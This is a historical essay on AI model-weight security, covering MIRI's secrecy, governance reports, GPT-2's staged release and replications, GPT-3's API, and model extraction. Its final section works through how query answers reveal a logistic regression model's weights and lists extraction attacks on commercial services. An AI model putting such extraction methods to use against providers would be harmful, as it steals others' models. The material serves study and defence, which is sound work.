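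Soares also argued that the worry itself slowed research. Staff avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether ideas there might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He added that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and that few outsiders found them useful.

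These reasons all concern what MIRI might publish, and Soares did not present the policy as a defence against theft. Secrecy may even attract thieves. A participant in an online discussion of MIRI's secrecy warned that powerful intelligence agencies would hack or surveil MIRI if they learned that it expected to build AGI within a year or two.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to get useful criticism, and it would have less to show donors. Scientists elsewhere would no longer be able to build on its results as they appeared.

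A donor who published yearly reviews of AI safety charities wrote that a charity claiming its work is valuable but secret may be telling the truth, but may also have found nothing worth publishing or be fooling itself. Refusing to fund such a charity would put pressure on it to reveal dangerous ideas for money. The donor suggested that a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, which would give outsiders some assurance but also increase the number of people who could leak it. The forum post *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* adds that for some areas of research nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed, so others may repeat its mistakes.

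Defenders of the policy replied that outsiders had not checked MIRI's work very closely when it was public. That is a fair point about how much outside checking was lost in 2018, but it is less convincing for a project close to AGI, because many more people would want to examine it and an undetected mistake would matter far more.

Even a project with adequate closure and excellent opsec can lose researchers to a competitor, or see them start their own company with what they have learned, as a reader pointed out when the memo appeared. Screening and non-disclosure agreements may discourage them from taking documents, but they will still remember which approaches worked. Dividing information among staff limits how much each person knows, but it also leaves fewer people who understand the whole system well enough to notice that something is wrong with it. If Yudkowsky was right that the key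 ideas save 90% of the labour, a senior researcher who changes jobs could do almost as much damage as a spy.

### Four and a half years in private

MIRI did not publish Yudkowsky's memo until 30 May 2022. Its staff had wanted to release it earlier but never produced a revision they were happy with, so they published the original with light editing and repeated reminders that it dated from 2017.

Some of the memo's content had been public all along. A 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy said that an adequate AGI project would need strong opsec and research closure, and that more detail would follow. But a reader in 2018 would not have known that "strong" meant cleared guards and an air-gapped server room. The most detailed account of what an AGI project should guard against was still private in 2019, when a public call for security specialists to work on such risks appeared.

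The texts published in this period may therefore show less worry about theft than people felt, because those most concerned about leaks had the most reason to keep quiet. The texts are a better guide to what could have influenced policy, since a government adviser or laboratory manager who had never seen the memo could not have acted on it.

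## Governance reports from 2018 to 2020 and what they recommended on theft

Yudkowsky's memo was still private when researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should manage advanced AI, began publishing reports and research agendas. In February 2018, 26 researchers published one of the best known, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They tried to foresee what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over roughly the next five years. The group included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, the Oxford political scientist Allan Dafoe, and Peter Eckersley, who had earlier written about the theft of computing time for brain emulations.

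Brundage and colleagues imagined attackers who rarely need to steal an AI system. In one fictional scenario, someone buys a cleaning robot with cash at an office supply store in Potsdam, hides a bomb in it and lets it follow a ministry's own robots into the building, where it recognises the finance minister and explodes. Software was even easier to get than robots, and Brundage and colleagues noted that researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

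They also limited their study to deliberate attacks. They considered races in which competing groups neglect safety a real and urgent danger, but left them for others to study. This left out one of the main reasons to worry about theft, because *Racing to the Precipice* and Bostrom's work on openness had linked a smaller lead to a more dangerous race.

### Espionage in the 2018 report

Brundage and colleagues warned that a successful attack on a system that uses AI could give the attacker its algorithms or trained models. Their examples were the theft of the data behind a social network's face recognition and the compromise of a program that analyses satellite images. In both cases the victim uses AI for an ordinary purpose, and the thief gains a particular tool or dataset.

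Brundage and colleagues doubted that efforts to keep dangerous AI code from spreading would fully succeed, because some developers would not comply and determined, well-funded groups could obtain the code through espionage. They still thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

This aim makes sense for something like automated phishing, where the damage depends largely on how many people can do it. Keeping a tool from thousands of petty criminals helps even if a few intelligence agencies have it. The same policy would be much less reassuring for the AGI project in Yudkowsky's memo, where a single reckless thief could cause a catastrophe.

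In the report's conclusion, Brundage and colleagues suggested that very capable future systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, so that someone with little expertise could hack and redirect them or build new ones. They did not discuss what a laboratory would have to do to prevent the theft of such a system.

### Access without a copy

One of their proposals, *central access licensing*, would let people use a model without possessing it. The model runs in a provider's data centres, and customers send it requests and receive answers. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) this way, mostly for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it could also prevent misuse.

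The provider can limit how fast each customer uses the model, which makes large-scale phishing slower or more expensive. It can also forbid harmful uses in its terms and take legal action against customers who break them. But a customer with a copy of the weights can ignore the terms and run the model as fast as their hardware allows.

Central access also reduces the number of places the weights could be stolen from. If a hundred customers each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of being robbed in a given year, at least one theft is more likely than not. With central access, the thief has to break into the provider, which can probably afford better security than most of its customers. But the provider becomes a more valuable target. Brundage and colleagues made this point about centralised computer systems in general, and warned that a provider's own staff might misuse the AI.

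The report lists other weaknesses of central access. Model extraction would still be possible. Central access achieves little if competitors can soon develop the same system themselves, and it keeps well-meaning researchers from examining the model. Some participants at the workshop that led to the report thought that concentrating so much power in a few organisations was the greatest danger from AI.

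Central access has become a common way to offer powerful models. *Structured access* (2022) presents controlled access as a general approach to deploying AI safely. It cites the 2018 report, along with research on stealing models through their answers and on hardware that protects models. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025), a survey updated since it first appeared, reports that the AI company Anthropic went further in April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, only to a small group of customers through limited programmes.

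### Checking the danger before publishing

Brundage and colleagues also suggested *pre-publication risk assessment*, in which researchers would ask what could happen if everyone had the capability a result describes, and then decide how much to publish. Security researchers already did this. They often published enough to demonstrate a weakness in a program but held back a finished tool for exploiting it, and they gave its maker time to fix the problem first.

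An AI laboratory can choose how much of a result to disclose. It can describe the achievement vaguely, publish an outline of the algorithm, or release the source code with a trained model and instructions. Each step towards openness reduces the skill and computing power that others need to reproduce the result. Many groups already released code without the settings needed to make it work well.

The report's example is a program that can imitate a particular person's voice. A criminal could use it to impersonate someone's employer on the phone, and a security tester could use it to check whether staff would be fooled. An assessment would have to weigh these uses against each other before anyone had much experience of either.

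Brundage and colleagues asked whether assessment might be premature while few critical systems relied on AI, and whether AI researchers would accept it, but they did not propose a fixed rule. They worried that companies might cite misuse to excuse ordinary commercial secrecy, so they wanted anyone who withheld research to give reasons in public. They also imagined an institution that would hold back a paper until it was safe to release, while ensuring that its authors received credit for the discovery.

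Since then, outside experts have begun to assess models as well as papers. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, independently evaluated Mythos Preview and found that its ability to carry out cyberattacks had improved substantially.

Results that a laboratory withholds after assessment are still on its computers. The report addresses this only indirectly, in a proposal for sharing risky results within a trusted group. To join, an organisation might need to have effective information security, commit to ethical standards and accept random inspections by other members or an outside agency. These conditions are the closest Brundage and colleagues came to asking AI laboratories to secure themselves, and they covered laboratories only as recipients of other people's sensitive work. Each new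 member would also be another place from which the results could be stolen.

### Chips that refuse to copy

The proposal most directly concerned with copying was for AI chips that would block the transfer of a trained model to another chip until the original had been deleted. Participants discussed it at the workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017. An ordinary computer can copy a file any number of times and keep the original, but with these chips the owner could only move the model, so the number of copies would stay the same.

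Brundage and colleagues suggested this as a way to control the number of AI systems of a certain kind, in case they were dangerous in the wrong hands or their rapid spread harmed the economy or politics. The measure would therefore restrict the model's owner as well as thieves.

Such a chip would also make theft easier to notice. An intruder could take the model only by removing it, so the owner would find out as soon as the model stopped working. However, the owner would still have lost the model to the intruder. The rule would also prevent ordinary backups, so a broken chip could destroy a model that had cost millions to train.

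A thief could steal the chip itself. Brundage and colleagues noted that engineers had built tamper-proof hardware for cryptography. Some of it reveals any attempt to open it, or has a layout that makes its workings very hard to examine. Similar protection for AI might stop a thief from using stolen hardware to copy a model. It could also let a company commit to safety rules by building them into a chip that would stop working if anyone tried to remove them.

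The idea was more realistic for AI than for computing in general, because AI increasingly ran on specialised chips, and changing those would be easier than changing every computer. But secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, nobody had developed any specifically for AI. Manufacturers in different countries would also have to adopt the same standards, and one of them might secretly build in a weakness. The report does not discuss the need to begin the protection during training, since a single copy of the model on an ordinary disk would let a thief avoid the secure chips.

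In April 2020 Brundage and many co-authors returned to secure hardware in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could prove their claims to outsiders. The report discusses *secure enclaves*, protected parts of a processor that keep data and programs hidden from the rest of the computer. Enclaves can help prevent the theft of data and models, but at the time general-purpose processors offered them and specialised AI chips did not. The report recommends that industry and academic researchers work together on security features for AI chips. This proposal is less ambitious than a chip that blocks copying, and it fits more easily with how companies use their models because the owner can still make backups.

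### Dafoe's questions about states and secrets

In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance*, a list of problems for the new field to study. He focused mainly on extreme risks, including the race that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had set aside. He asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to develop superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory doesn't yet know which abilities will come first or how to make them safe.

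Such a laboratory would have much worth stealing, and spies might learn what it expected before the public did. Dafoe mainly considered what governments might do in this situation. He asked when a state would "control, close, or securitize" AI research if general AI came to look like a critical military or economic asset. Securitizing research means treating it as a matter of national security. A government that did this would presumably try to keep foreign spies out, but it would also gain power over the laboratory, which is what Yudkowsky feared about military-grade protection.

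Dafoe also pointed out that the machines used to train a system might afterwards run thousands of copies of it. He used this to explain how a new ability might spread through the world very suddenly. A thief would benefit too, because running a stolen system would take much less computing power than training one.

The only thing he wrote about seizing was computing power. He suggested that AI capabilities could jump if an "expansionist entity" took over the world's many poorly secured computers. Eckersley and Sandberg had been concerned about the same resource in 2014.

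If countries agree on safety rules for AI, each will want to check that the others are following them, but an inspector may learn how the systems work. Dafoe also asked whether developers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that outsiders could examine the objectives and learn fewer technical secrets. Krakovna had suggested a similar separation two years earlier, and neural networks pose the same difficulty for both proposals.

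### The search for a security expert

The plainest public statement about theft in these years appeared in June 2019 in an online post, *Information Security Careers for GCR Reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Zabel and Muehlhauser worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, but they wrote the post from their own experience and did not claim to speak for their employer.

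They expected that, as AI improved, states and other attackers would launch increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks on the leading projects to steal "AI-related intellectual property". They thought two harms were likely unless highly skilled security teams stopped these attacks. A malicious or careless group might use stolen technology to become the first to deploy transformative AI. Theft might also make races between AI developers more intense and less stable, leaving too little time for safety research and testing.

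The reports stated these harms briefly and did not model them or estimate their likelihood. The argument that a careless thief might deploy first is fairly simple and requires only that the victim would have been more careful. The claim about races is less certain, because catching up sometimes made the race safer in the later model by Stafford and colleagues.

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that, as far as they knew, their view was common among people who had studied the safety and strategy of advanced AI for several years, though those people disagreed about the details and about how large the different risks were. They did not conduct a survey, but they were in a good position to know, because staff at OpenAI, MIRI, CSET and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had commented on the post. Their remark suggests that specialists talked about theft much more than they wrote about it.

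In February 2018, the month *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. The expert would work out which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help implement them, and encourage more specialists to enter the field. Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy still had not found anyone.

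Zabel and Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy found it hard to hire a security expert. Good security experts could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often involved leading large teams. Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual role that matched no recognised job title and would do less for the person's career. It also knew too little about security to judge candidates confidently, and it had to be particularly careful because whoever it hired would learn the weaknesses of its grantees' systems and might have access to sensitive information. Finally, it feared that grantees would feel unable to turn away someone their funder had sent.

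The numbers they gave were small:

| Period | Demand for security experts in work on catastrophic risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 3 to 15, mostly in AI | "Probably" |
| Within 10 years | More than 25 | More likely than not |
| Within 10 years | More than 75 | "Plausible", if AI projects grow and attacks become much more intense and sophisticated |

These figures cover only specialised roles connected with reducing catastrophic risks, not all the security staff that AI companies would need. Even so, they show how little of this work existed in 2019. A project that wanted the guards, staff screening and air-gapped servers in Yudkowsky's memo could have hired all 15 people and still needed more.

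Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people who already cared about catastrophic risks should train in security. They thought such people would pay more attention to state attackers and the dangers specific to AGI than other candidates with the same skills, and might also accept a less prestigious job. A reasonable objection is that a server has the same weaknesses whatever its administrator thinks about AGI, and that an experienced professional would protect it better than a committed beginner. Their post partly answers this by suggesting that people learn the job first at a company such as Google or an intelligence agency such as the American NSA or British GCHQ.

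That route would take years, and Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended it only to people who could accept not finding directly relevant work within the first couple of years. One reader, who already worked at Google, commented that the post had persuaded him to apply to spend six months there as a security engineer, and that he was about to start.

In the post, Zabel and Muehlhauser also called for security expertise for work beyond protecting computer systems. They thought new cryptographic methods might let countries or companies prove certain facts to each other, such as how they were using their computing power, without revealing their secrets. Being able to do this might make them more willing to cooperate on AI.

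### Release against the developer's will

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a June 2020 research agenda by two computer scientists about how AI could cause human extinction. It focuses on *prepotent* AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop once it was deployed. Such AI need not be as intelligent as a human in every respect.

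They distinguished five ways in which a misaligned AI whose behaviour is incompatible with human survival might be deployed. Developers might fail to coordinate with each other, might not realise how powerful the system is, or might not realise that it is misaligned. Someone might also release it deliberately. The fifth is *involuntary deployment*, in which the system goes into use against its developer's wishes.

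Theft could put a dangerous model into use even after a laboratory has decided never to use it. Suppose the laboratory tests a new model, discovers that it is dangerous and keeps the weights on a disk only for further study. A thief who knows nothing about the test results might copy the weights and run the model. The laboratory could prevent this by deleting the weights, but then its researchers could no longer study what went wrong.

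*Reimplementation security*, one of the 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger proposed, deals with a similar problem. People with access to a powerful AI system might work out how it functions and build a version without its safeguards. Research in this area would try to make that harder. It overlaps with research on model extraction, but also addresses the concern that the copy could be less safe than the original.

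Another direction, *shareable execution control*, would let several parties control an AI system together. This could also protect the weights if no single party had all of them. In a simplified version, one organisation stores a random number for each weight, and another stores the weight minus that number. If a weight is 0.7 and the random number is 5.2, the second organisation stores −4.5. Neither number alone reveals the weight, so a thief would have to break into both organisations.

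The two organisations could run the model together through *secure multi-party computation*, a set of methods for calculating a result from several secret inputs without revealing them. Brundage and colleagues discussed these methods in 2018 as a way to protect people's private data. They warned that the methods can increase the computation needed, often by several powers of ten, which would be a serious obstacle for a large neural network.

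### Theft as a share of the proposals

Three of the five documents contain lists of proposals that make it possible to measure how much attention theft received. The table counts proposals whose main purpose includes preventing someone from stealing, copying or rebuilding an AI system:

| Document | Proposals | About theft or copying |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, main recommendations | 4 | 0 |
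| Brundage and colleagues, topics for further research | 18 | 1 (secure chips) |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommendations | 10 | 1 (secure hardware) |
| Critch and Krueger, research directions | 29 | 1 (reimplementation security) |

That makes 3 of 61, or about 5%. A broader count that included central access, the trusted sharing group and some of the privacy proposals might double or triple the share. Dafoe scattered his questions through the text, so they are harder to count this way. The post by Zabel and Muehlhauser is almost entirely about security.

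The three proposals in the table are also for new technology that chip designers and researchers would have needed several years to develop. An AI laboratory worried about theft in 2020 would have found little in them about screening staff, deciding who should be able to read the weights, or detecting intruders.

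## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first widely debated decisions to withhold weights

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the dangers of a result before deciding how much of it to publish. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages.

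OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI wrote that it was not sure withholding GPT-2 was the right decision and called the decision an experiment. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but hoped that withholding it would at first limit how many organisations did so and give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences.

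### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI adopted a policy of *staged release*, which meant publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse after each one. It had first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million weights, and later used slightly higher counts:

| Date in 2019 | Weights released | Also published | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | No score given |
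| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes, part of the training data | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

The scores, out of 10, come from a survey in which researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

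OpenAI also gave the larger models to selected partners before publishing them. A group at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, which showed that extremists could do the same. But by November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen any of them write code to do so.

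OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, which OpenAI did not consider accurate enough to use alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If 1 in 100 articles on a website were machine-written, and a detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, then among 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. About five in six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would fall to about one in eleven.

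### Two students rebuild the model

In August 2019, while the full GPT-2 model was still private, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) that they had no earlier experience with language models and wanted to show how many people could do the same. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud computing prices.

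Gokaslan and Cohen first had to reconstruct the training data. OpenAI had disclosed that it collected web pages linked by users of the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that other users had rated well. Gokaslan and Cohen collected such links from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text, and removed non-English pages, near-duplicates and very short documents. To split the text into tokens, they used the program OpenAI had released with the small model.

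The Brown graduate students who copied GPT-2 adapted their training code from Grover, a model that a University of Washington team had built to generate fake news and study how to detect it. They needed to change few of Grover's settings, and their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. In 2023, people were still downloading the dataset they had built to train it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

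Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had made an earlier attempt to replicate GPT-2 that spring, which he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. A Google programme that gives researchers free computing let him use a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. He spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project, and announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

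Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than the original. The usual measure for language models is *perplexity*. If a model gives the correct words in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-nine chance has a perplexity of 9, as if it were guessing among nine equally likely words. Leahy reported these results in his *Addendum*:

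| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

His model had the same number of weights as OpenAI's, and he had at least as much hardware. But OpenAI's paper left out some of the training settings and how the program fed text to the model, so he had to guess these details. He thought his copy was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2.

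### Why nobody needed to steal GPT-2

A group that could spend $50,000 had little reason to break into OpenAI's computers for GPT-2, because it could legally build a similar model from published information and learn how to train the next one. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion weights. A thief would also have gained a few months at most, since OpenAI planned to publish the full model if its partners found no serious problem.

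Leahy's results show that someone who rebuilt GPT-2 from the paper might get only a poor imitation. Copying the weights would have given them the real model in under a minute. Gokaslan and Cohen did better than Leahy partly because they could reuse Grover's code, which did not yet exist when OpenAI made its announcement. Like Leahy, they got free computing from Google, which a spammer would have had to pay for.

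Theft would therefore have been most useful to people who wanted to misuse GPT-2 but could not train it, probably including many spammers and some propagandists. OpenAI was worried about these people when it withheld the model, but after August they could download the students' version. By 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Simon Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

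The groups that rebuilt GPT-2 and kept it private also had to protect their copies from theft, as did the partners that received the full model from OpenAI. OpenAI's contract could forbid partners from passing the model on, but it could not prevent an intruder from stealing it.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI was looking for attention. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, in tweets collected by the publisher Packt, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists. Researcher Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone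 from replicating it.

The complaint about science was stronger than the one about publicity, because outsiders could not check OpenAI's results on the full model. It weakened somewhat as OpenAI released larger versions, and the replications showed that "preventing" was too strong a word. The complaint about publicity is harder to judge. The press reported that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", which made OpenAI famous, but OpenAI's own announcement was more cautious.

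Supporters of withholding the weights cared less about GPT-2 than about what would come after it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can continue sustainably only if researchers consider how others might misuse their models. The magazine also ran an opposing essay, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

Leahy had argued that publishing his copy of GPT-2 would do more good than harm, and an hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers did not change his mind. He decided not to publish after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an essay quoted at length in a discussion post of the same name, Leahy explained that he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. But he believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers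 would need to be used to delaying a release without fear of ridicule. He thought that overruling OpenAI now would make that habit harder to form.

Readers of the discussion post pointed out that keeping the model private was a gesture that involved little sacrifice, because Leahy knew by then that his copy was weak. Leahy had already written in his addendum that even a poor copy might save someone computing, because they could continue training from its weights. One reader also asked whether it was good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models.

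OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had some effect on other developers. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover also released their models in stages, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But Salesforce published a large language model at once, and its chief scientist argued that the model's dangers were a reason for openness. Withholding a model as practice for more dangerous ones can also reduce credibility, since people who have heard one false alarm may ignore the next. Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later warned against basing government policy on imagined future risks, because nobody knows how severe they will be. According to Willison, Clark still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

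### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its treatment of GPT-2 an experiment in *responsible disclosure*, security researchers' term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI waited several.

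In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison holds. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out accidents, arms races and the ordinary benefits of open science. Publishing a discovery can help both those who want to cause harm and those who want to prevent it, and they listed the factors that determine which group gains more.

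An attacker gains little from a publication if he would have had the knowledge anyway, can't understand it, or lacks what else he needs to use it. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A new idea helps expert groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

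Defenders likewise gain little from what they already know. Beyond that, the publication has to lead more people to look for a defence, an effective defence has to exist, and putting it in place has to be affordable. Software flaws do well on these conditions, and Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often does worse:

| | Flaw in a program | Convincing fake text or speech |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since there are many flaws to find | Some could rebuild a published model, but few could have had the original idea |
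| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw | Sometimes detection, which attackers can learn to evade |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, if many people have to change their habits |

Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of a company's chief executive over the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it would need permission to listen to calls and would sometimes flag real people.

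A similar case arose outside computing in 2003, when a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosing the flaw helped defenders less than he was used to, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that a laboratory may as well publish because another soon will. If every laboratory reasoned that way, they would all publish work that none of them should. They advised researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

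The framework is more convincing as a reason to distrust the software analogy than as a way to decide a particular case, because it gives no method for weighing the factors against each other. With GPT-2, attackers could rebuild the model, which favours publishing it, but people can't easily learn to distrust everything they read, which favours withholding it.

Shevlane and Dafoe name three main ways in which attackers could get knowledge that a laboratory has not published: discovering it themselves, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when someone else publishes. They leave out theft, which would be a fourth. If a government can steal the weights of a model that a laboratory has withheld, then withholding them keeps the model from weaker attackers and from honest researchers working on defences, but not from the most capable attacker. The case for withholding weights therefore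 depends partly on how well a laboratory can guard them.

### GPT-3 and the interface

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and announced on 11 June that people would use the model through an API (application programming interface). This was a form of the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described in 2018, and the weights would stay on computers that OpenAI controlled or rented. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision the year before to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse. OpenAI was now offering selected users a free two-month trial, with sales to follow.

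The first of OpenAI's three main reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing the models was that selling access would help pay for its work. Another was safety. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI as saying that it could not predict how people would use its models, so it felt safer to release them in a form where it could adjust access later. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

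On 22 September 2020, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a licence that let Microsoft use GPT-3 in its own products. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, although OpenAI continued to offer the model through its API, for which it said it had received tens of thousands of applications. Microsoft also owned the supercomputer on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so the safety of the weights depended on Microsoft's security as well as OpenAI's.

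The commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 once it saw no serious misuse. But GPT-3 was a commercial product, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep the weights even if no serious misuse appeared. In January 2025, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). By then, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had reduced OpenAI's lead.

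Both reasons also depend on the weights staying private. Someone who stole GPT-3 would not have to pay to use it, and OpenAI could not cut off their access. The thief would also save far more than someone who stole GPT-2, because hardly anyone could afford to train a model like GPT-3 in 2020.

### What OpenAI wrote about theft

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its posts of August and November 2019 discuss at length who might rebuild the model and what people might do with it, but they do not mention theft. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report, discusses staged release, research with partners and concerns about misuse. In a later comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, OpenAI again described the GPT-2 and GPT-3 decisions as questions of how to release a model.

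This was reasonable for GPT-2, which OpenAI intended to give away. It is more surprising for GPT-3, but OpenAI wrote its public explanations of the API for customers and other researchers, and a company has good reasons not to tell them how it protects its model weights. OpenAI's publications are therefore weak evidence of how much its staff worried about theft.

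## Copying a model through its answers: what "model stealing" meant to security researchers

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but sold the model's answers, which contain information about the weights. Security researchers had been studying this kind of leak for years. From 2016 onwards, they usually used "model stealing" to mean model extraction by a customer, not a break-in.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined cloud services from companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML. These services trained a model on data a customer uploaded, then used it to answer queries. Google and BigML also let the customer charge other people for each query, which is profitable only while those people can't copy the model.

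### One equation per query

Their simplest target was *logistic regression*, a common model for estimating the probability that something is true. It multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns this score into a probability:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Anyone who knows *p* can reverse the second step, because ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) equals the score. The attacker chose the inputs, so each answer gives a linear equation in which only the *d* weights and the constant are unknown. With *d* + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them.

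Suppose a lender's model predicts from two inputs, income and debt, whether an applicant will repay a loan. Both inputs are on a scale where 0 is a typical value. The attacker sends three queries:

| Income | Debt | Model's answer | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1192 | −2 | *w*₂ + *b* = −2 |

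The constant is therefore −1, the weight for income is 2 and the weight for debt is −1. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1, the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 88%. The attacker can now calculate this without paying the lender for another query.

The queries are suitable if no answer can be worked out from the others. If the attacker had asked about (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the third answer would have followed from the first two, and the attacker would know the sum of the two weights but not either weight on its own.

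Three queries would be enough however much data the lender used to train the model, even a million past loans.

### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tried extraction on two commercial services, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts. In every case below, the copy gave the same answer as the original on all the inputs they tested:

| Service | Data | Queries | Time |
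|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Incomes of adults | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | German credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The attack on the income model cost 15 cents at Amazon's prices.

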